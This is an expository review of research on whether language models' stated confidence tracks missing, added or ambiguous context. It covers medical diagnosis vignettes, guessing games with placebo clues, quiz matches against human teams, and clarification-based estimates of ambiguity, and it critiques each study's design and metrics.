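For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short descriptions of patients whose memory problems came from either an Alzheimer-type disorder or depression. The evidence ranged from strongly favouring one diagnosis to favouring neither. A third of the cases were clear, a third included conflicting findings, and a third lacked important information, such as cognitive testing or an account from a relative. Nazzal tested each case with three versions of the prompt, for a total of 135 trials. The main model, gpt-4.1-nano, had to choose a diagnosis and state the probability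 that it was correct.

The table leaves out the evenly balanced cases, which have no correct answer. Each row averages 36 trials.

| Type of case | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 84% |
| Conflicting findings | 86% | 78% |
| Missing findings | 94% | 73% |

Confidence fell in both harder conditions, but it fell further when findings were missing, where accuracy was higher. All five errors in the worst group of cases occurred when moderate evidence of Alzheimer's disease appeared alongside signs of depression. The model was right in only four of those nine trials, but its average confidence was still 73%.

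Nazzal reports a smaller effect, with confidence falling 4.8 points when findings were missing and essentially unchanged when they conflicted. These figures come from a regression that also adjusts for how strongly the findings favoured one diagnosis. Without the adjustment, confidence across all 135 trials was 9.7 points lower for missing findings and 4.5 points lower for conflicting ones. Removing a finding usually weakens the evidence, so the adjustment removes part of the effect that a context sweep is meant to measure.

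The cases with missing findings were different cases, not shortened copies of the clear ones. Some may also have stated that a result was unavailable, since the materials for writing them included "missing-information cues", and that statement could itself have lowered confidence. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It presents the same 50 synthetic patients with 25, 50, 75 and 100% of their evidence, so each patient serves as their own comparison.

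*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, describing confidence as largely insensitive to the loss of clinical information, but neither of its two tests removed a finding from a patient's case. The paper tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions.

The first test added a warning to the question. The strongest warning was that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. The second test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

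| Model | Accuracy, without and with the strongest warning | Confidence, without and with the strongest warning | Chose "insufficient information" after the correct option was removed | Confidence in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83%, 84% | 81%, 80% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78%, 80% | 91%, 90% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71%, 68% | 90%, 86% | 37% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75%, 75% | 91%, 90% | 16% | 97% |
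| Mistral-7B | 50%, 50% | 99%, 97% | 24% | 99.8% |

The warning left the medical content unchanged and accuracy stayed nearly the same, so it was reasonable for confidence to stay the same too. The problem is that four of the five models were clearly overconfident before any warning, and Mistral-7B was almost certain of answers that were right half the time.

In the second test, "insufficient information" was a false description, because the question still contained all the information needed to answer it. A doctor who knew the answer but didn't find it on the list would have no true option to choose. High confidence in a wrong option is still an error, especially at 97% or more, but the test can't measure how the models would respond if a symptom or test result were missing.

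The two studies are therefore compatible, because a model's confidence can fall when a case lacks a finding but not when the model is given a general warning. The studies also differ in the number of possible answers, the medical subjects and the models, which would make a direct comparison unreliable.

Stated confidence also depends on how the experimenter asks for it. In Nazzal's experiment, naming the two diagnoses instead of labelling them A and B lowered confidence by 3.2 points, two-thirds of the reported effect of missing findings. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) found a more extreme case in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the hospital records of 300 patients and asked whether each would develop a kidney injury.

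| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record only | 49.0% | 0.856 |
| With a list of the most influential features | 52.0% | 0.856 |
| With four solved examples | 68.3% | 0.937 |
| With both | 75.3% | 0.939 |

The feature list came from a separate statistical model and described the patient in question. It raised accuracy by 7 points when the examples were already in the prompt, but barely changed confidence. Adding the examples raised confidence by about 8 points. An experimenter who compared only the first and third rows might conclude that confidence rises with useful context, although confidence was almost the same for right and wrong predictions within each format. The model is small and two years old, but with any model, the prompt's format should stay the same at every level of context.

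A model's confidence can fall after a specific finding is removed even when the model was using the evidence badly. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which deleting a disease's name from the patient's history sharply lowered the model's preference for a diagnosis, because the model had relied on the name as a shortcut. In another case, removing skin findings weakened a diagnosis of lupus, which was medically reasonable because lupus often affects the skin. A change of the same size can reflect good or bad use of the evidence, and telling them apart requires knowledge of the disease.

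### Newer models

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 50 realistic conversations in which users ask for medical advice. Afrasyab took the conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench collection and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A good reply would point out what was missing, ask about it or qualify the advice.

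Language models graded the replies, and the result depended on which model did the grading. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, the share of replies that were too definite ranged from 6% for Opus to 28% for Gemini, with GPT-5.5 at 14%. When the three models from other companies judged instead, GPT-5.5's share rose to 30%. Two independent clinicians read 50 of the replies and approved of 52% and 70%, while the four automatic judges approved of 66 to 84%. The published rates of overconfident advice may therefore be too low.

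Deleting half a message also didn't reliably remove what the model needed. Of the 33 shortened requests Afrasyab examined, 14 were still answerable, and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks where medical uncertainty was irrelevant. In 24 of the 33, the cut fell in the middle of a word, which could alert a model that something was missing. Limiting the analysis to medical requests that had lost relevant information changed the average rate of overconfidence only slightly, from 24% to 21%.

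A second test used multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Afrasyab removed the description of the patient and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The four models still chose a medical answer for 10 to 20% of the questions, which was scored as a failure even if the answer was correct. On MedMCQA, the same procedure gave failure rates of 86 to 92%, because many of those questions are short and make sense without a patient's description. If Afrasyab had used only MedMCQA, the models would have appeared almost unable to notice missing information.

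Models that make errors on partial evidence sometimes get the answer right when given the rest. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models received evidence in stages and could submit a diagnosis at any time. When a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early, it ranked the right one first in 49 to 78% of cases once the evidence was sufficient. In those cases, the model had enough medical knowledge to find the right diagnosis but answered before it had enough evidence.

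The most recent models also vary widely in how often they abstain when nothing is missing. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, they replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. The question itself stayed complete, as in the test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues.

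| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Abstention rose by an average of only 5 points across the eight models, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. An experimenter who ran only the second version would conclude that Astra recognised 74% of the faulty questions, although it also abstained on 63% of the sound ones.

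According to the published rates, Astra chose the correct option about 34% of the time when it was present and a wrong one about 3% of the time. After the replacement, it chose a wrong option about 26% of the time. So when the answer it would have chosen was gone, Astra abstained only about a third of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option. This is a poor result for a model that was so accurate when it did answer. The wording of the option may have contributed, because "I abstain" doesn't mean that every answer is wrong. In Afrasyab's version for the licensing exam, the extra option was "None of the other answers is correct", the instructions included a hint that it might apply, and the four models chose it 82 to 94% of the time.

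## Guessing games with clues revealed one at a time

Hiding part of a paragraph often removes a fact that the model might remember anyway. A guessing game avoids this problem because the model can't remember a secret that someone has just picked. If the only clue is that the secret is a city in Asia, hundreds of cities fit, and even an ideal predictor would be unsure. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such games to test whether a model's confidence rises as clues accumulate, and whether the clues cause the rise.

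In one game, Twenty Questions, the clues are answers to yes-or-no questions about something like a television. In the other, they are answers to open questions about a city, such as its climate or region. Two language models created the dialogues. The Hinter had the secret answer and gave a helpful clue at each turn, and the Guesser gave its best guess and indicated whether other answers still fitted. A dialogue ended when the Guesser was right and judged that nothing else fitted. Zhang and colleagues discarded dialogues that never reached this point and kept 226 for Twenty Questions and 223 for cities, averaging about eight and seven turns respectively.

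The models in the test read a fixed dialogue up to a certain turn and then guessed, without asking any questions of their own. This makes the experiment a context sweep in which the target stays the same and the context grows by one clue at a time.

Zhang and colleagues also used two sets of quiz questions, TrickMe and GRACE, in which the clues get steadily easier. Even the first clue is meant to fit only one answer, so someone who knew enough would be certain from the start. The quiz questions therefore mostly test model uncertainty, while the guessing games begin with a lot of data uncertainty.

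### Five measures of confidence

The experiment covered two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, open models from 2024. Each model made a guess, and the experimenters then measured its confidence in that guess in five ways:

- Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives when prompted.
- Reasoned confidence is the same number, given after the model reasons step by step.
- Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that match the guess.
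- P(True) is the model's probability for "True" when it must label the guess true or false.
- P(Sufficient), the paper's own proposal, is the model's probability for "Yes" when it must judge whether the clues are enough to conclude that the guess is the answer.

This last measure, the sufficiency probe, should be low for a lucky guess. If the clues leave two equally likely cities, a guess is right half the time, so the correct confidence is 50%. But the clues don't settle which city is the answer, so the correct sufficiency is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues scored the probe against accuracy, which would make even a perfect judge of sufficiency look underconfident.

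### Scoring calibration and order

Dialogues differ in length, so Zhang and colleagues place each turn by the fraction of the dialogue completed. Turn 3 of 6 and turn 4 of 8 are both at level 0.5. They group turns of similar level into B bins and compute the information-level calibration error:

InfoECE = (1/B) Σ_b |acc_b − conf_b|

Here acc_b is the share of correct guesses in bin b, and conf_b is the average confidence in that bin. Zero is best, and the paper gives the result in percentage points.

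Their other score, Kendall's τ, measures whether confidence rises over a dialogue. It compares every pair of turns:

τ = (pairs where confidence rises − pairs where it falls) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a model's confidence over four turns is 20%, 50%, 40% and 80%. Confidence rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls only from 50% to 40%, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67, or 67 on the paper's scale. The sequence 90%, 90%, 90%, 95% scores only 50, because its three tied pairs count in the denominator but not in the numerator. Ties therefore lower the score of any measure that tends to repeat the same value.

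A confidence measure could score perfectly on both InfoECE and τ without using the clues. If it always gave the average accuracy for that stage of a dialogue, its InfoECE would be zero, and its τ would be 100 if accuracy rose steadily. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring calibration at each fixed turn, but a measure based only on the turn number could pass that test too.

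### The main results

The table gives InfoECE followed by τ for the larger model of each family.

| Measure | Llama 70B, Twenty Questions | Llama 70B, cities | Qwen 72B, Twenty Questions | Qwen 72B, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 59.6 / 17.6 | 65.5 / 16.9 | 47.9 / 68.0 | 67.0 / 52.8 |
| Reasoned confidence | 58.4 / 34.5 | 70.2 / 18.2 | 51.4 / 72.3 | 64.6 / 79.0 |
| Self-consistency | 33.0 / 29.0 | 56.9 / 2.6 | 45.7 / 28.9 | 68.9 / 12.5 |
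| P(True) | 67.8 / 40.8 | 80.0 / 3.3 | 42.1 / 68.9 | 57.6 / 54.9 |
| P(Sufficient) | 13.1 / 48.4 | 5.3 / 81.5 | 45.9 / 66.8 | 28.3 / 83.8 |

The two kinds of stated confidence and P(True) mostly had calibration errors between 40 and 80 points across all models and datasets. The models were far too confident, especially about cities, where they guessed correctly on only 13 to 19% of turns. The sufficiency probe did much better with Llama 70B, with an error of 5.27 on cities, but with Qwen 72B on Twenty Questions it was no better than most of the other methods. On the quiz questions, self-consistency had the lowest error in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

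The published error of 96.04 for Llama 70B's reasoned confidence on GRACE is probably a mistake. An error that large would require accuracy close to 0% or 100% at every level, but the model's average accuracy was 48%.

### Should confidence rise at every step?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reliable measure of confidence should rise consistently as useful information arrives. Whether they are right depends on which answer the confidence refers to. Suppose the secret city is Bogor, in Indonesia, and four cities are possible, each with an invented probability. The next clue is that the city is inland.

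| City | Before the clue | After the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 50% | 0% |
| Kathmandu | 20% | 40% |
| Ulaanbaatar | 20% | 40% |
| Bogor | 10% | 20% |

The probability of the best guess falls from 50% to 40%, although the clue is true and useful. The best guess was Tokyo and is now either of two equally likely cities. The probability of Bogor doubles. A true clue that only eliminates candidates never lowers the probability of the secret answer, because fewer candidates share the total, though a vaguer clue can lower it.

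This explains why τ was usually higher when Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in the true answer instead of the current guess. For Llama 70B on cities, τ rose from 2.6 to 62.8 with self-consistency but fell from 16.9 to −11.2 with stated confidence. The researchers suggest the usual increase shows that models can partly recognise when the clues match the correct answer, but ordinary elimination would also produce it.

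An ideal predictor's confidence in its best guess can't fall on average as clues are revealed. In the example, the clue was equally likely to have been "coastal", which would have made Tokyo certain. Confidence averages 70% over the two possible clues, up from 50% before the clue. But it can fall in any one dialogue, much as seeing "steep" before "bank" can raise entropy, so the ideal τ for the current guess is below 100. Nobody has worked out how far below, so it is hard to judge whether 84 is good.

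An experimenter who lists the possible answers could calculate the ideal curve for each dialogue. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) comes close to this by tracking the entropy of the candidate distribution in guessing games. Entropy fell steadily over the turns, with most of the drop near the start. Confidence can change very differently from entropy. If there are 16 equally likely answers and each clue rules out half of those remaining, entropy falls by 1 bit per clue, but the chance of guessing correctly rises from 6.25% to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%.

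A rational reasoner should expect the probability of an answer chosen in advance to stay the same on average. Before the clue about the coast, Tokyo has a probability of 50%, and the clue is equally likely to change it to 0 or 100%. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to test language models. If someone can predict from a model's current belief which way it will move, the model isn't updating properly. The paper reports such predictable changes across many models and subjects. In a guessing game, the experimenter can predict that the probability of Bogor will rise, but only because they know the secret.

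*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* has a better requirement, that confidence should change by as much as the model's chance of answering correctly does. If a clue makes a correct answer less likely, confidence should fall. The paper tests this by correlating the two changes across different amounts of evidence for the same question. A measure that rises by the same amount with each new piece of evidence gets no credit. Untrained sufficiency prompts had correlations between 0.25 and 0.45, and training raised the highest correlation to 0.72.

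### Replacing a clue with an empty exchange

Zhang and colleagues used a placebo test to check whether the number of turns itself affected confidence. They measured confidence at one turn, then continued the dialogue with either the real clue or an uninformative exchange. For cities, the placebos included "Are there roads in the city?", answered with yes. For Twenty Questions, one placebo question was "Is it what it is?"

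Both continuations add one question and one answer, so comparing them controls for the extra turn. Van Buuren's shortened paragraphs could not provide this control. An ideal predictor's confidence would not change after a placebo.

Four models, five measures and two games gave 40 comparisons. The real clue changed average confidence significantly in 27 of them, and the placebo did so in 18. If placebos had no effect, a 5% threshold would produce about two significant results by chance. So confidence often changes in response to something other than information about the answer. The 27 also include changes in the wrong direction, such as a 9.29-point fall in Qwen 7B's stated confidence after a real clue about a city.

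The size of the changes is more informative than the number of significant ones. This table averages the published changes, in percentage points, over the eight combinations of model and game. The last column averages the absolute values of the placebo changes, so rises and falls don't cancel.

| Measure | Change after placebo | Change after real clue | Real minus placebo | Average size of placebo change |
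|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −1.0 | +2.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Reasoned confidence | −0.5 | +4.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Self-consistency | −0.5 | +5.8 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| P(True) | +0.9 | +7.3 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| P(Sufficient) | −7.3 | +8.1 | 15.4 | 7.7 |

The average change in P(True) is small, but some individual changes are large. On cities, a placebo raised P(True) by 14.61 points for Qwen 72B. For Llama 8B, the placebo raised it by 11.75 points, more than the real clue did. On Twenty Questions, a placebo lowered it by 12.93 points for Qwen 7B. An experimenter therefore can't correct for turn count by subtracting a fixed amount.

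The sufficiency probe distinguishes real clues from placebos best. Its value rose after the real clue in seven of the eight combinations and fell after the placebo in seven. Zhang and colleagues count the fall as a strength, since the probe lowers the value after useless turns. But a placebo doesn't remove any clues, so if a value of 41% was justified before someone asked about roads, it is still justified afterward. Qwen 7B's value dropped to 20%. If the correct change after a placebo is zero, the sufficiency probe made the largest errors of the five measures on placebos.

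The fall may have happened because asking whether a city has roads suggests that the person has learned very little so far. A listener might infer this, and a model trained on human conversation could make the same inference. The models also guessed again after the placebo, so some of the change may come from a different guess. Accuracy figures for these turns would help to settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

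A real clue lowered the sufficiency probe's average only for Qwen 72B on cities. The average fell from 65.0% to 52.0% after the real clue and to 53.2% after the placebo, so the two had nearly the same effect. Yet this combination also has the study's highest τ for the current guess, 83.8, which means that confidence nearly always rose between an earlier turn and a later one. It is hard to see how both results could describe typical turns, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict.

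Adding turns can also move two measures of confidence in opposite directions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) followed short factual questions with requests to answer again, which gave the model no new information. Over successive turns, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell while its accuracy stayed flat. On the same turns, the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer often rose, and P(True) barely changed. The fall in stated confidence was mostly limited to this model.

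### The same clues in a summary

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the dialogue with a short summary of the same clues, and the sufficiency probe's average for Qwen 7B on Twenty Questions dropped from 63.13% to 13.23%. If the two versions contain the same information, at least one of these averages must be wrong by about 25 points or more. This makes it hard to accept the published abstract's description of the probe as "robustly tracking evidence accumulation".

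Accuracy hardly changed with the summaries, moving by at most about 2 points in the examples the paper gives, which suggests that they kept the important clues. Zhang and colleagues think the summaries removed signs of turn structure that the probe uses. If so, the probe responds partly to the layout of the clues.

For Llama 70B, the summary lowered the probe from 34.80% to 15.30%, although the model answered correctly about a third of the time with either format. According to an appendix, summaries improve the probe's calibration for large models and worsen it for small ones. However, the appendix appears to have swapped its figures for the two Llama models, because they don't match the main results. Both sets of figures fit a simpler explanation, that summaries lower the probe, which improves calibration if the probe was too high and worsens it if the probe was about right.

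*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* shows a different weakness of sufficiency prompts. The untrained model's confidence followed the amount of evidence. With the first two of the three facts needed for a chain of reasoning, its sufficiency score was 0.71, but it answered correctly only 6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' placebos are obviously empty, so they can't detect this kind of error. A harder placebo would be a relevant clue that adds no information, such as "the city is in Asia" after a clue that it is in Japan.

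The choice of dialogues also favours measures that rise with turn count. Every dialogue used ended with the Guesser finding the answer, so a late turn was always close to success. The discarded dialogues include cases where many clues still left the answer open. In those cases, a measure based on the evidence would stay low, but one that only tracked turn count would still rise. Running the experiment on the discarded dialogues would be a good test of the sufficiency probe.

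### Comparing models with human players

These experiments don't show how a person's confidence would change with the same clues. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), the source of one of the two quiz sets, was designed to compare people's confidence with models'. Experienced quiz writers wrote its 243 questions, each with about five sentences of clues. In live matches, 17 human teams played against each other and against three models. A moderator read the clues aloud, and teams could buzz to interrupt. Teams lost points for wrong answers, so a good player buzzed only when fairly confident.

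One question is about Van Gogh's self-portraits. It opens with a clue about an artist who used a relative's DNA to recreate a missing feature, and mentions a bandaged ear only near the end. GPT-4o buzzed early with "Rodin statues", while the human team waited and answered correctly.

The models became more accurate as the clues got easier:

| Share of clues revealed | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy |
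|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 9% |
| 40% | 24% | 23% |
| 60% | 31% | 32% |
| 80% | 40% | 43% |
| 100% | 52% | 54% |

For most of a question, these models were more accurate than three-quarters of the human players who wrote down a guess after every clue. But most human teams had a better balance of correct and incorrect buzzes, so poor judgement about when to answer hurt the models more than lack of knowledge did.

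Sung and colleagues then looked only at moments when a guess was correct. For most of the question, people would have buzzed at more than half of these moments, and models at less than 45%. As more clues appeared, people became more likely to buzz when they were right, while models became less likely. The decline may not mean that models fail to gain confidence from evidence, because the calculation ignores everything after a player's first buzz. Models often buzz early, so the later figures may come mainly from questions where their confidence had stayed low. The human figures come from only fifteen people.

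The test was also harder on models than on people. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence as they wrote, and their instructions encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. They did not target human players in this way. As with the word-sense test set 42D, choosing items by a model's mistakes makes similar models look overconfident. The researchers also set the models' buzzing thresholds on ordinary questions, aiming for the models to buzz before an average player. Those thresholds make models buzz too early on questions designed to mislead.

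GRACE's own score, CALSCORE, depends on more than calibration. For each clue, it multiplies the model's confidence by 1 if the guess is right and by −1 if it is wrong, and it gives the clue less weight if many human teams had already answered correctly by that point. Suppose a guess has a 25% chance of being right. A confidence of 25% scores an average of 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25 = −0.125 before weighting, while a confidence of zero scores 0, so a model that reports its true chance of success does worse than one that reports zero confidence. CALSCORE suits a contest in which players must decide whether to buzz, but a context sweep needs a score that rewards accurate probabilities at every step, such as log loss.

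## Ambiguous questions with the missing context supplied

Most of the experiments so far began with a complete text and removed part of it. Researchers can also begin with a question that lacks a needed detail, supply the detail and measure how much the model's uncertainty falls. For example, "Who is the president of this country?" doesn't specify the country or the date. An experimenter who knows what is missing can add text that resolves the ambiguity and changes little else.

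### Answering under each clarification

Input clarification ensembling, the method of Hou and colleagues, estimates I(Y;C|X), the value of the missing text, for a question whose intended meaning nobody has recorded. It has five steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "'This country' refers to the US".
2. The model under test answers the question ten times with each clarification added.
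3. A further prompt groups answers that mean the same thing, and the experimenter computes the entropy of the answers under each clarification.
4. The experimenter pools all the answers and computes the entropy of the pool.
5. The pooled entropy minus the average of the separate entropies is the estimate of data uncertainty. The average itself is what remains after clarification, which serves as a rough estimate of model uncertainty.

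The calculation is the same as for BALD, but it compares several versions of the question instead of several models, so the result estimates data uncertainty.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Robert Borden held the office until July, when Arthur Meighen took over. Suppose the two clarifications are "at the start of the year" and "at the end of the year", with equal weight. The table shows entropies in bits for three invented models.

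| Model | Borden / Meighen, start of year | Borden / Meighen, end of year | Pooled entropy | Average entropy | Estimated data uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the dates | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fairly sure of the dates | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Knows only the two names | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

All three models might split their answers evenly on the original question, so only their answers to the clarified versions can distinguish them. The original question is equally ambiguous in all three cases, but the estimate falls from 1 bit to zero as the model's knowledge gets worse. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the question is clear or that the model can't use the missing detail.

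The method also never uses the model's answers to the original question. A model that always answered "Borden" without a clarification would still get an estimate of 1 bit if it knew the dates. The estimate therefore describes the question, and a separate test is needed to show whether the model's confidence responds to the ambiguity.

### Missing and mistaken clarifications

The estimate depends heavily on the clarifications. If the first model writes only "at the start of the year", a model that knows the dates always answers "Borden" and the estimate is zero. If three of four clarifications refer to the start of the year, the pool is 75% Borden and the estimate is 0.81 bits, although the question is the same. Paraphrases that leave the date open are worse, because the answers stay split under each one and the method counts the whole bit as model uncertainty. The first model can also cause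 the opposite error by inventing readings nobody would intend, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

Hou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 200 questions from AmbigQA to measure the effect of better clarifications. AmbigQA's annotators had marked ambiguous questions and written out their different readings. AUROC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unambiguous one, so guessing gives 50.

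| Source of the clarifications | AUROC | Estimate, ambiguous questions | Estimate, unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.7 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on AmbigQA | 67.1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| The dataset's own | 89.8 | 1.52 | 0.53 |

GPT-4's clarifications revealed less than half of the uncertainty that the dataset's own clarifications did. They still helped a lot, since the entropy of GPT-3.5's answers without clarification scored only 54.9. The score of 89.8 with the dataset's clarifications may be inflated, because the same dataset supplied the labels. On instructions with more obvious gaps, such as "Rearrange the objects on the table in ascending order" for a table that lists size, weight and price, generated clarifications scored 81.3 and the dataset's own scored 96.7.

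Small samples also bias the estimate. If a model guesses from so many names that no two of its answers match, then with four clarifications and ten answers each, the pooled entropy is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits, and each separate entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The estimated data uncertainty is then 2 bits even if the clarifications had no effect, so the model's ignorance is counted as ambiguity. An experimenter could detect this bias with a placebo, by running the same calculation on four sets of ten answers to the unchanged question.

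Hou and colleagues drop a clarification as invalid if the model can't answer the question under it. This removes nonsensical clarifications, but it also removes valid ones when the model lacks the information to answer.

### Which words cause the uncertainty

A single uncertainty figure for the whole question doesn't show which detail to add. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, divide the figure among the ambiguous phrases. In one example, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank.

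If each reading has a probability of one half and the answer is yes only for a customer at a financial institution, the answer is yes a quarter of the time and its entropy is 0.81 bits. Clarifying "the man" removes 0.31 bits on average if done first and 0.50 bits if done after clarifying "the bank". By symmetry, the figures are the same with the two phrases swapped. If each phrase were credited only with the entropy it removes when clarified last, the credits would add up to 1 bit, which is more than the total of 0.81 bits.

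The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over every order in which one could clarify the phrases:

φ_k = Σ_A [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × I(Y;C_k|x,C_A)

Here n is the number of phrases, and the sum runs over every set A of other phrases that someone might clarify before k. In the example, each phrase's share is the average of 0.31 and 0.50, about 0.41 bits, and the shares add up exactly to the total.

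To compute the shares, one language model finds the ambiguous phrases and another writes possible readings of each. A third answers the question under every combination of readings, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning. The researchers calculate the entropies for partly clarified questions by averaging the fully clarified ones, which keeps every share from going negative. Five phrases with two readings each already produce 32 combinations.

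That averaging treats the readings of different phrases as independent, but in the bank example they are related. Lee and colleagues point out that a bank robber is unlikely to be at a riverbank, and the same is true of a bank customer. If the man's identity always implies a financial institution, the answer is yes half the time, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of which comes from not knowing who the man is. Treating the readings as independent gives a lower total and attributes half of it to the word "bank". Lee and colleagues report detecting ambiguous inputs better than earlier methods on AmbigQA and on AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous sentence pairs, but detection only requires the total to be roughly right.

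### Errors on ambiguous questions

If an uncertainty score mixes ambiguity with ignorance, it should predict wrong answers less well when some questions are ambiguous. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues built 539 sets of matched questions to test this in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). One question in a set asks for the Indo-Aryan language of the Jammu region that India added to its official list in 2003. Another, which doesn't name the region, asks which Indo-Aryan language "mainly spoken in that region" has official recognition in India. GPT-5 drafted the versions with a missing detail, but people had to edit 218 of 592 drafts and reject 26, which suggests it is hard to remove exactly one needed detail.

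Three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered 65 to 69% of the complete questions correctly. When given the incomplete versions, Llama asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 3.5% of the time, Qwen did so 0.7% of the time, and Gemma never did. These rates are low partly because the prompt told the models to provide only the answer.

Goloburda and colleagues then counted any direct answer to an incomplete question as an error and measured how well each uncertainty score ranked errors as more uncertain than correct answers. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. For Gemma, the ratio for the average entropy of the answer's tokens was 0.59 on complete questions and 0.38 when incomplete ones were mixed in. For the confidence that Qwen stated after answering, the ratio hardly changed, from 0.57 to 0.56. So a model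 can rate its answer as doubtful without asking for the missing detail.

Information about which questions are ambiguous should improve error prediction. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried this by training one predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones. They weighted the two using either the dataset's ambiguity label or a classifier's estimate of ambiguity. The table gives the rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B.

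| Questions and uncertainty score | Score alone | With estimated ambiguity | With labelled ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, entropy of answer meanings | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, entropy of answer meanings | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, six scores combined | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |

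(Iterative prompting tests whether a model changes its answer after the prompt suggests another.)

The estimates often helped more than the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. In the last row, however, the labels made the score slightly worse while the estimates nearly tripled it, which suggests another explanation. The classifier's inputs include uncertainty scores, so its output can help predict errors for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. The AmbigQA labels came from people, so the gains from them are better evidence of how much knowing about ambiguity helps. Those gains are modest, at 0.05 for one score and 0.02 for all six combined.

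The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has at least two defensible answers, 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor using only the entropy of the answers gave a 73.8% chance of error. Adding the ambiguity estimate lowered this, as intended, to 0.0%. But the estimate was only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet, so the drop in predicted error seems far too large for the evidence.

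### Added facts and added details

As with van Buuren's paragraphs, added text can lower a model's uncertainty by supplying a fact instead of resolving an ambiguity. Nan and colleagues asked a model which energy transformations occur when someone turns on a battery-operated flashlight. The question is clear, but the model split its ten answers evenly between "electrical to chemical to light" and "chemical to electrical to light", apparently because it did not know that a battery stores chemical energy. Stating this fact should make the model more certain, but an ideal predictor would learn nothing from it, so any fall in log loss would come from reducing the model's own error.

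Nan and colleagues added missing context to physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with ten options per question. They used only questions on which a model's answers varied a lot. Another model read the conflicting answers and named the missing concept, and a web search supplied a short passage about it.

| Model and subject | Entropy before | Entropy after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
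|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, physics | 1.76 | 0.94 | 30% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, chemistry | 1.77 | 0.71 | 37% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B, physics | 1.83 | 1.59 | 28% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, chemistry | 1.90 | 1.64 | 31% | 36% |

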